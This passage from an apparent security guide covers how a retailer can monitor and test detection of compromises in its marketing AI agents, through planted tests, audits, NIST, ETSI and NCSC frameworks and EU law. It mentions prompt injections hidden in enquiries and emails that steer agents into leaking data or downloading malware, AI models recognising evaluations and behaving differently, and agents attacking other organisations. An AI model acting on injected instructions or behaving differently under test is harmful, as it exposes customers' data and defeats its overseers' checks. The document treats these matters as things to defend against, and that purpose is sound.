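If the retailer runs 30 tests and the team notices all of them, the true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the team missed 10% of such incidents on average, it would have a 0.9³⁰ chance of noticing all 30, or about 4%. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance would be 21%, so a perfect result would not be surprising.

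By convention, statisticians look for the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance. If m is the miss rate, then

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests, all noticed | Upper limit of the miss rate (95% confidence) | Three divided by the number of tests |
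|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortcut applies only if the team notices every test. One miss in 30 tests raises the upper limit to about 15%, and three misses raise it to about 24%.

These figures can help answer the board's question. In the earlier example of 100 retailers, the absence of alerts was much more reassuring when sensitivity was 90% than when it was 50%. Detecting all 30 test attacks supports the higher figure, provided that real attacks are as easy to notice as the tests.

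The tests also have to differ. Thirty copies of the same enquiry would mostly show that one rule works. If 24 of the tests were enquiries and six were uses of a stolen token, the limit for stolen tokens would be 39%, even if the team noticed all six. The retailer should report a separate result for each kind of attack.

Test results also become less relevant as they age. If the retailer ran 30 tests a year, about one every 12 days, the first result would be almost a year old by the time it had all 30. If a supplier had replaced the agent's model during that year, some of the results would come from a system no longer in use.

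### Why real attacks may be harder to notice

The coordinator can plant only attacks that somebody has thought of, and she may know which rules the monitoring uses. A real attacker may use a method that no rule covers, or keep rewording an injection until it works, as the AI models did in Chen and colleagues' tests. A fixed list of test enquiries would reproduce neither.

She also has to keep her tests harmless and reasonably short, so she cannot copy 20 real customers' details a day for a year or break into a supplier. Staff may also learn to recognise her style, or pay closer attention when they expect tests. Rao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI models, which have sometimes detected evaluations and may behave differently as a result. They also warn that controlled tests before release cannot account for the variety of real use.

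A team could notice every test attack and still miss many real ones. Suppose it notices 98% of attacks that resemble the tests and 20% of all others, and that half of real attacks resemble the tests. It would have a 55% chance of noticing all 30 tests, but it would miss 41% of real attacks.

But some real attacks are easier to notice than a careful test. For example, the burst of queries in the Klue breach should stand out more than a single lookup of a fake customer.

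The retailer can make its tests more realistic by asking an outsider to design some of them from published breaches, and by running some at night and during the November sales. It can also vary their size. The coordinator could copy 1,000 fake records in a day, then 200, then 50, then 20, to find out when the team stops noticing. She can then tell the board roughly how many records a thief could take each day without setting off an alert, which is easier to act on than a miss rate.

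### What the AvePoint survey says about confidence

AvePoint's 2026 survey suggests that a board without test results would be unwise to rely on its managers' confidence. Among respondents who were "very confident" that their organisation could prevent unauthorised access to data, 72% had experienced an AI-related unauthorised-access incident in the past 12 months, as had 62% of those who were "extremely confident".

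AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) presents the research as independent and names Osterman Research as a partner. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the same survey, states that AvePoint commissioned it. AvePoint sells software for controlling what AI can access, so it benefits if customers doubt their existing controls.

The 750 respondents were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. About a third worked in healthcare, a third in finance or insurance, and a third in government. All three sectors handle sensitive records and none is retail, so the rates may not apply to retailers.

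AvePoint asked respondents about their confidence in the ability to "prevent unauthorized access to data", and 82.7% chose one of the top two answers. AvePoint did not publish the question about incidents. Respondents may have counted anything from a criminal using a stolen token to an employee seeing a colleague's salary through an AI assistant. AvePoint's separate lists of AI "breaches" are very broad and include inaccurate content and the discovery of unapproved tools.

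The survey shows that many people who trust their organisation's defences know of a recent failure. It does not show that confidence makes an incident more likely, although AvePoint suggests that confidence may be a sign of risk. The more confident of the two groups had fewer incidents, and AvePoint gives no figure for respondents less confident than either. Some respondents may also have become confident because they fixed the cause of an earlier incident.

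The question also did not cover detection. As in the other surveys, the 38% of extremely confident respondents who reported no incident may include some who failed to notice one, and an organisation with good monitoring might report more incidents.

Other surveys found different patterns. FusionAuth (2026), which sells login software, reported that 84% of "extremely confident" organisations had an incident, compared with 65% of all respondents. Kroll, a risk consultancy, found that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. The results may differ partly because maturity is supposed to describe an organisation's security practices, whereas confidence describes a respondent's opinion of them. All of these companies sell products or services that address the problems they measured.

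Confidence also depends on who answers. Heimdal, a security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals and found that 29% of senior US executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. If the retailer's board asks only the marketing director, it may get a more optimistic answer than the analyst who reads the alerts would give.

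### What certificates and audit reports test

An outside auditor's opinion should be more reliable than a manager's confidence, but its value depends on what the auditor examined. The retailer is most likely to see ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and assessments based on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. A certificate means an auditor has checked the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. ISO's catalogue summary, *Information technology*, lists monitoring, measurement, internal audit and management review among the requirements. The organisation decides what to monitor and how, and the standard sets no minimum detection rate.

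The standard's guidance on logs, which Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* reproduces, is mainly about whether an AI system works properly. It suggests using logs to trace what the system does and to detect performance outside the intended operating conditions. If a thief used the lead-handling agent's token from another computer, the agent would keep working as intended. The guidance also leaves the retention period largely to the organisation, so a supplier that deletes its logs after thirty days could probably still get a certificate.

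A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a supplier's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. The security criteria require the supplier to monitor its systems for signs of malicious activity and to assess what it finds, but they do not specify what share of attacks it must detect.

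A Type 2 report can be good evidence that a control operates, but a supplier could pass the auditor's test while missing most attacks. For example, the auditor might select 25 of the year's alerts and confirm that an analyst reviewed each within a day. A compromise that the monitoring missed would have produced no alert, so it could not be in the sample.

The AI Controls Matrix deals with detection in more detail. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and a questionnaire with 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's separate *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), for auditing companies that use AI, tells auditors to check that monitoring covers prompt injection and data theft through AI output, that alerts reach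 the right people, and that someone has documented normal behaviour and follows up on anomalies.

The guidelines come closest to planted tests where they call for "evidence of regular testing of anomaly detection logic". They also call for penetration tests of how the company has set up its AI services, and for incident exercises that consider a compromised supplier. They do not specify how many tests to run, whether to warn the monitoring team, or what share of the tests the team should notice, so a company that had run one test and failed it would still have some evidence to show.

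The guidelines suggest measuring the percentage of incidents that the company detected itself. This can show how much the company relies on outside warnings, but it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. If the retailer detected eight incidents itself and heard about two from suppliers, it would score 80%. If ten more remained undiscovered, its own monitoring would have caught only 40% of the 20 incidents.

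The matrix requires companies to restrict each agent to the tools and plug-ins it needs, but the audit steps for that control cover consent settings, anonymisation and the mapping of users' identities. An auditor who followed only those steps would not notice that the lead-handling agent could list every customer. A general review of access rights elsewhere in the guidelines might catch the problem.

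### The case for certification and its limits

Certification can set a minimum standard. A supplier that keeps no logs and has nobody to read its alerts has a poor chance of detecting a compromise, and it should struggle to pass a competent audit. The retailer could not afford to audit every supplier itself, but one audit can serve all of a supplier's customers.

It also makes suppliers easier to compare. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry where suppliers can publish their certificates and their answers to its questionnaire. When it launched the AI version of this programme, the Alliance reported that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Sierra and Zendesk sell customer-service agents, so a retailer choosing a chat agent could look them up in the registry.

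The evidence behind the entries varies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that Level 1 is a self-assessment without an outside audit, while Level 2 requires an independent assessment. It also acknowledges that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows "the management system exists", and offers the matrix for assessing further security controls.

Level 2 has changed since its launch in November 2025. It originally combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. In March 2026, the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* set out how certification bodies should assess the matrix itself during an ISO audit. The retailer should therefore check when and how a supplier obtained its Level 2 listing.

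The main objection to certification is that an auditor can check paperwork without measuring the share of compromises that detection catches. This applies especially to the automated score, because an AI system grades the supplier's written answers. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that the Alliance introduced an earlier version for cloud services because self-assessments had varied in quality. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that, in that version, Alliance members could resubmit as often as they liked and other companies up to ten times. A supplier could use the feedback to fix its controls or only to improve its wording.

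In a survey that Strata Identity, a seller of identity software, commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 84% of organisations doubted they could pass even a conventional audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls. The retailer would therefore still learn something about a supplier from a certificate, although Salesloft's success with Zscaler's security questionnaire shows that good answers can guarantee little.

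The retailer can ask a certified supplier how many simulated attacks it ran in the past year without warning its monitoring team, how many the team noticed, and how long it took to notice them. If the team noticed 18 of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 28%. The retailer should also ask what the attacks were, since a supplier that expects customers to compare these numbers has a reason to choose easy tests.

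## How responsibility is divided in organisations and in published frameworks

In most companies, several departments share the work of looking after planted tests, log copies and alerts. The marketing team usually owns each marketing AI system. The team decides what the system is for, pays for it, and can say whether an unusual action was part of its plans. Security and privacy staff set the rules and monitor the system. Internal auditors, who belong to neither group, check that both are doing their jobs. Auditors call these three groups the "three lines". An executive accepts whatever risk remains.

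The separation is useful because people are poor judges of their own work. A marketing team benefits when its chat agent sells, so the team has little reason to look for the agent's failures. The analyst who wrote a detection rule should not be the only person to decide whether it works. The executive has to decide what to do about risks that nobody can remove at a reasonable cost. For example, the supplier of the copywriting assistant might refuse to say whether it has checked its model for backdoors. The retailer can then change supplier or accept the uncertainty, and whoever chooses should sign and date the decision.

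A mid-sized retailer may have one security analyst and no internal audit department. It can hire an outside auditor for a few days a year or ask someone in finance to do the checks, since an accountant can compare two token lists without understanding AI.

### When marketing buys its own AI

This arrangement works only if security staff know a system exists. In 2026 the consultancy BCG surveyed 300 chief marketing officers worldwide, and about half said marketing leads decisions on its own AI investment. Another 14% named the chief executive or the board, and 15% named the strategy department. In BCG's separate survey of chief executives, 72% said they were the main decision-maker on AI across the company. Both groups could be right, because the first survey asked about marketing and the second about the whole company, but a security manager might still be unsure whose approval a new agent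 needs.

BCG asked who leads investment but not who monitors the systems afterwards, so the survey does not measure how many marketing AI systems lack an owner for security. Marketing also has good reasons to choose its own tools. Problems start when the purchase is the only decision anyone makes. The marketing director signs the contract for an AI agent and assumes that the supplier or the IT department handles security. The security manager hears about the agent after its launch and assumes that marketing checked it, so the agent has a budget owner but nobody reads its alerts.

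The respondents' companies are probably much larger than the retailer, since 43% reported spending more than $15 million on marketing AI this year. About 8% were starting to connect several agents to run some types of campaign autonomously. Lacking an owner is more serious in that case, because fewer people see what the agents do. According to BCG, leading marketing chiefs are working with technology teams to appoint "AI governance owners", who design limits for the AI. That should help, although these owners may not be the people who respond to an alert at 02:30.

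To enforce ownership, the retailer's finance team could refuse to pay for an AI tool until the register lists both the tool's owner and the person who reads its alerts. This check would not cover free tools or AI features that a supplier adds to existing software.

### Responsibilities at the example retailer

The table shows how the retailer could divide the work.

| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | How somebody else checks it |
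|---|---|---|---|
| AI register | Each tool's owner updates its entry; the security analyst searches for missing tools | Marketing director | The auditor compares the register with the token lists |
| Logs | The security analyst copies them; the privacy officer decides when to delete personal content | Security manager | The auditor asks for all the records from a random day |
| Alerts | The security analyst investigates; the tool's owner explains what the tool should have done | Security manager | The test coordinator plants incidents |
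| Supplier notices | Whoever receives one forwards it to a shared security address the same day | Security manager | The coordinator sends a fake notice to a tool's administrator |
| Retrospective search | The security analyst, with an outside specialist | Chief operating officer | The coordinator plants incidents months earlier |
| Shutdown | The security analyst or the tool's owner, whoever is available first | Chief operating officer | The coordinator runs two drills a year |

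Only one person is responsible for each task, because two people sharing it can each assume that the other has acted. The marketing director is responsible for the register because her department buys the tools. The chief operating officer is responsible for the retrospective search because it may reveal gaps in the security manager's monitoring.

Supplier notices need to go to a shared address because a single recipient may be on holiday or may have left. In early August 2026, Beacon CRM, which sells customer-database software mainly to charities, told its customers and Britain's data protection regulator about a breach, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. At a small charity, such a notice could easily go to a fundraiser who has never dealt with a security incident.

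Either the analyst or the owner should be able to shut down an agent without asking the other. If they wrongly cut off the lead-handling agent for two hours of a ten-hour day, about 200 enquiries wait for a person. If they wait two hours while a thief uses the agent's token, the thief can copy 1,000 customers' records, even with the limit of 500 lookups an hour. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so the retailer can require both the owner and the security manager to approve it.

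A calendar helps ensure that less urgent tasks get done. The hours below are rough assumptions and exclude time spent on alerts as they arrive.

| When | Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Copy the suppliers' logs and check for missing records | 52 |
| Every month | Count false alerts, reread closed alerts and adjust thresholds | 36 |
| February, May, August and early November | Review the register, tokens and permissions | 64 |
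| About every 12 days | Run one planted test | 90 |
| March and September | Run a shutdown drill and send a fake supplier notice | 16 |
| December | Carry out a retrospective search | 120 |
| January | Review the accepted risks and report to the board | 8 |

The total is 386 hours, about a fifth of one employee's working year. Many mid-sized companies can afford that, but it is too much to add to a full-time job without removing other duties.

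Nobody has established how often a company should do these things. Participants in NIST workshops asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule, respond to events or do both, and Rao and colleagues' report on the workshops lists this as an open question. The retailer could keep to its calendar and add a review whenever a supplier replaces a model, a tool's owner leaves or researchers publish an attack on a similar product.

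### An escalation rule

Another workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An escalation rule answers this in advance. It tells the analyst when to stop investigating alone, whom to call, and what to do if nobody picks up the phone. The retailer's rule might be:

> If the tool's owner cannot explain an alert within one hour, the person handling the alert revokes the tool's token and calls the security manager. They do both immediately if somebody has opened a canary record, created an unexplained administrator account or sent customer data to an unknown address. The security manager tells the privacy officer immediately and the chief operating officer within four hours. If someone does not answer, the caller tries the next person on the list.

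The one-hour limit means a thief who stays within the lookup limit can copy at most 500 more records while the analyst waits for an explanation. The privacy officer hears early because a legal reporting period for the incident may already have started.

The rule doesn't help until someone reads the alert. In the retailer's planted tests, a token was used at 02:30 and nobody noticed for six and a half hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* similarly describes how problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. The retailer could let its software revoke the token automatically after the most serious alerts. A false alarm at night would only delay some customers' replies until morning.

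Several closed alerts can also matter when taken together, as they did at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. When the analyst closes a third alert about the same system within a month, the retailer could therefore send it to the security manager, whatever the analyst concluded about each alert.

AI agents do not escalate anything unless someone sets them up to. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email with a hidden prompt that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A trained employee might forward a suspicious email to the security team, but the lead-handling agent would process it like any other message. Its owner should therefore ask the supplier whether the agent can hold suspicious messages for a person to review.

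### Four measures for the board

The board would learn little from the number of alerts or known incidents, because that number can rise when detection improves and fall when people stop looking. The retailer could instead report these four measures, shown here with invented results.

| Measure | Result | Why it could look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing AI tools that the last review found missing from the register | 3 of 24 | Nobody searched thoroughly |
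| Main marketing AI systems with a full year of logs | 1 of 4 | The logs leave out messages or tool calls |
| Planted tests that the team noticed | 27 of 30, half of them within 50 minutes | The coordinator chose easy tests |
| Time needed to cut off an agent's access | 35 minutes | Staff knew when the drill would take place |

The board knows from the second result that next December's search will be inconclusive for part of the year for three of the four systems. The third result is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as 24%.

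Participants in the NIST workshops raised two problems with measures like these. Measures tend to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve them (Goodhart's law), and people tend to search where data is easy to get (the streetlight effect). The retailer might report excellent results for its chat agent only because that agent has the best logs. To reduce both problems, the auditor could collect the figures and report them separately for each system.

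### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

Published frameworks can help a company notice a task it has forgotten. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, recommends listing agents and keys in an inventory. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 desired outcomes in six groups: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the draft gives separate advice on securing a company's own AI, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

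The draft also gives each outcome a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Megas and colleagues stress that "foundational" does not mean low, and call the ranking subjective. The table shows some of the priorities for securing a company's own AI, the part of the draft that applies to marketing AI.

| Outcome | Priority |
|---|---|
| Keep logs and make them available for monitoring | 1 |
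| Monitor software and its data, including the actions of AI | 1 |
| Monitor external service providers | 1 |
| Find out what happened in an incident and why | 1 |
| Keep an inventory of software and services | 2 |
| Monitor how staff use technology, including AI tools | 2 |
| Include suppliers in incident planning | 2 |
| Correlate information from several sources | 3 |
| Assign roles and responsibilities | 3 |
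| Escalate incidents | 3 |

Monitoring AI's actions gets a 1 because AI can create data and run its own code without a person involved. The draft suggests monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. It also recommends making a human responsible for the system's actions but lets the company choose whom.

The priority of 3 for correlating information seems too low for marketing AI. To notice a stolen token, the retailer has to compare customer lookups with enquiries, or the agent's log with the database's. A company that dealt with all the priority 1 items first would collect the necessary records but might not compare them until much later.

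There is a reasonable case for giving log correlation a priority of 3, because the draft assumes that a company already has a cybersecurity programme, and mature programmes ordinarily correlate logs. The draft also gives correlation a 1 where a company uses AI for defence. But the retailer has only one analyst, who may never have connected the marketing systems' logs to any others. The retailer should therefore raise the priority to 1, which the draft allows.

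The priorities may also change before NIST finishes the document. The public comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no later draft.

### Whether monitoring an AI supplier needs anything new

Monitoring external providers gets a 1, but Megas and colleagues add that the methods are the same as for other providers, so "there are no AI-specific considerations". The breaches at Drift and Klue largely support this, because checks for unfamiliar internet addresses or bursts of queries would work just as well for a supplier of accounting software.

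These checks would miss an attack like the towel enquiry of 18 November, in which the lead-handling agent used its own token from its supplier's usual address and made only two searches. The evidence was in the text of the enquiry and the arguments of the tool calls, which someone monitoring an ordinary supplier would have little reason to collect. A supplier can also replace the model behind the chat agent without any change in the agent's logins or uptime.

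Other parts of the draft support the same conclusion. Its advice on AI's actions calls for "new monitoring". Because the retailer's agents take most of their actions on suppliers' servers, much of this monitoring has to cover suppliers. In the same row as the statement about AI providers, the draft recommends logging requests to third-party services and their responses, which for a chat agent are the conversations themselves.

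The statement is therefore right about stolen access but wrong about changes in what the AI does. To cover both, the retailer should ask each AI supplier for the model version that produced each reply, the history of changes to prompts and settings, any stored memories, and the arguments of every tool call. A supplier may refuse some of this. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues complained that they could not see what third-party applications would do with their data.

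### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

For their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and followed references and suggestions until they had 87. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, but the report gives the total as more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The result is a good list of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how many companies have each problem.

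The report divides monitoring into six categories. The last column gives a possible sign of compromise at the retailer.

| Category | Question | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The chat agent accepts returns after 60 days |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | The lead-handling agent stalls because a thief has used up its hourly lookups |
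| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Copywriters find their drafts odd |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | An enquiry contains instructions for an AI |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Marketing email goes to people who have unsubscribed |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many companies' assistants begin to recommend the same doubtful website |

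Only one of these signs would naturally go to the security team first. A copywriter might complain to the supplier about the drafts, and customer service might correct the returns policy without asking why it changed. Tool owners should therefore report unexplained changes to security, even when they look like quality problems. The report's definition of security monitoring is also about where a system is vulnerable, which is different from whether somebody has already exploited it.

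Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring AI after release. They were often unsure what to measure, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. The workshops took place before ETSI adopted its standard for AI security in December 2025, so the gap may have narrowed a little. The report also leaves open who should monitor, and when an AI feature in a commercial product is too minor to need monitoring. On the second question, the retailer could consider what the feature can access. A tool that only suggests subject lines needs much less attention than one that reads customers' replies.

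### NIST's control overlays and the change from "AI" to "SI"

NIST is also writing more detailed instructions, called control overlays. An overlay selects security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST originally called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS.

An executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", required US federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". On 20 October, NIST renamed its control overlays project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Despite the new name, the overlays still cover ordinary assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. NIST has not changed its older documents, so anyone looking for US guidance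 needs to search for both terms.

The overlays are not ready for the retailer to use. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, updated on 20 October, still lists no draft beyond the January outline. The outline covers only predictive AI, with examples about machine maintenance and screening job applicants. The volume on AI agents, which the retailer needs most, is planned last.

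The controls proposed in NIST's outline include event logging, regular log review, continuous monitoring and penetration testing. They do not include threat hunting, the control in the general catalogue that comes closest to a retrospective search, but NIST describes the list as incomplete.

### How the frameworks compare

Two standards and a set of British recommendations are alternatives to NIST's drafts. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard to which some AI suppliers are certified, leaves organisations to decide what to monitor.

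ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard (EN 304 223) for the security of AI systems. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include human responsibility for the system, documentation of data, models and prompts, and monitoring of the system's behaviour. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consultancy's summary, adds that the maintenance phase involves reviewing logs and looking for anomalies.

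For each principle, ETSI names the groups in the AI supply chain that are mainly responsible. This makes the standard more useful than ISO/IEC 42001 for dividing work between the retailer and its suppliers. One company can belong to several groups, so the retailer would also have a developer's responsibilities if its staff wrote their own agent.

Britain's NCSC published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, which appeared in a blog post. The NCSC recommends logging, auditing and monitoring agents as part of security operations, and being able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also says a company should be able to trace each action to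 a particular system or user. Damore's summary for SC Media UK adds that each agent should have its own identity and credentials that soon expire. If the retailer followed this advice, a stolen token would stop working sooner, and no two agents would appear in a log under the same name.

In joint guidance from May 2026, quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance*, the NCSC and its partner agencies call explicit accountability and rigorous monitoring "essential prerequisites" for using agents, and advise companies to start with low-risk tasks. A retailer that followed this advice might let the lead-handling agent draft replies for several months before allowing it to send them.

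The table compares what each document asks for. None of them is a law, although some laws require similar records.

| Document | Logging | Monitoring | Retrospective search | Testing of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (voluntary draft) | Yes, priority 1 | Yes, priority 1 for AI's actions and external providers | No separate outcome; investigation follows a detected incident | The underlying framework includes learning from tests and exercises, with no minimum detection rate |
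| COSIS outline (incomplete, predictive AI only) | Proposed | Proposed | Not on the list | Penetration testing proposed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (certifiable standard) | Covered by a control; the organisation largely decides how long to keep logs | Required; the organisation decides what to monitor | No | Internal audit required, but no planted tests |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (European standard) | Log review during maintenance | One of the 13 principles | Not among the principles | A principle on testing, aimed at the AI system during development |
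| NCSC post (interim advice) | Recommended | Recommended | Auditing of agents' activity recommended; press summaries mention no search for past compromises | Press summaries mention none |

The documents agree most on logging and monitoring. The tests they describe are mainly meant to find weaknesses in the AI system and do not measure how many attacks the monitoring team notices. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines go furthest, calling for regular tests of anomaly detection.

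None of the five clearly requires a company to search old records for a compromise that nobody suspects. A company could follow all of them and still have nobody looking for an intruder who arrived before its monitoring began, so the retailer has to assign that search itself. At 120 hours, the search is the largest item in its calendar and probably the first that a busy manager would postpone. This is another reason for the chief operating officer to be accountable for it.

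## Legal duties to keep records and report incidents

Standards and guidance are mostly voluntary, but several laws require companies to keep records or report incidents. In the European Union (EU), the most important one for marketing AI is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data in any kind of system. The EU AI Act has more specific rules about logs, but they will apply to few marketing systems and have not taken effect yet. The examples below assume that the retailer is based in the EU.

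### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as "high-risk". Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs for at least six months. The company that uses the system has a similar duty, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

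If the retailer's scheduling agent were high-risk, its supplier would normally have to keep the logs for at least six months instead of deleting them after thirty days. Six months of logs would have covered the Drift intrusion, but not an average BRICKSTORM one. The Act also doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so a log could comply without containing everything an investigator needs.

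Suppliers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A large theft of customer data might count as such a violation if the AI system caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the supplier or the system's user becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

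Most marketing AI is not high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It does not include answering shoppers' questions or writing product descriptions.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk because it cannot use the exemption for low-risk tasks. Marketing tools often profile customers, for instance by predicting who will buy towels, but this does not make them high-risk because the rule applies only to systems already in Annex III.

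The retailer could still make its marketing AI high-risk by using it for another purpose. The high-risk uses in Annex III include targeting job advertisements, assessing creditworthiness, and inferring emotions from biometric data such as a voice. The scheduling agent might become high-risk if the retailer used it to choose who sees its job adverts, and so might a chat agent that decided which shoppers could pay in instalments. If the supplier had not intended that use, the retailer could take on the supplier's duties as well. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

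The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a tool for targeting job adverts that went on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt from the logging rules for years.

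The duty to report incidents starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it probably has no practical effect until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply before then.

Some other parts of the Act already apply to marketing AI. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the EU did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. This duty affects the retailer's chat agent, but it does not require anyone to keep logs or report a compromise.

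### Security and breach notification under the GDPR

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The retailer is the controller of the customer database. A supplier that handles the data on the retailer's behalf is a "processor". Both must have security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology and its cost.

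A personal-data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Only some compromises of marketing AI meet this definition.

| Event | Compromise of the AI? | Personal-data breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction causes the lead-handling agent to email five customers' details to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
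| A thief uses the agent's token to change customers' addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Someone adds a false style rule to the brand library | Yes | No, if the library contains no personal data |
| The chat agent confuses two customers with the same name and shows one the other's order | No | Yes |

The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it notifies the authority later than that, it must explain the delay. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report, and this record could later help the retailer connect several small incidents.

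### When an organisation is "aware"

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains the deadline in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An alert alone does not always meet this standard. The controller may first carry out a short investigation, which has to start as soon as possible and should take longer only in exceptional cases.

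Strong outside evidence can make a controller aware immediately. If a customer forwards an email in which the retailer's lead-handling agent mistakenly sent her somebody else's order details, the 72 hours start when the retailer receives her message. If she only reports a suspicious email that mentions her own recent order, the retailer can first check whether an intruder has been in its systems.

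The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach, in principle, once its processor reports it. The processor must report "without undue delay" and should not wait until it has assessed the risk to customers. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for this report, so a contract can add one. The EDPB's guidelines do not explain how to treat a warning as vague as Salesloft's first notice about Drift.

### A timeline for the retailer

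In this invented example, a thief steals the lead-handling agent's token from its supplier in January 2027.

| Time | Event | Effect on the retailer's GDPR deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 10 January, 03:00 | The thief copies 1,000 customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers | None, because the retailer does not know |
| Friday 15 January, 16:00 | The supplier discovers an intruder in its own systems | None yet, but the supplier must warn the retailer without undue delay if it finds that the breach affects the retailer's data |
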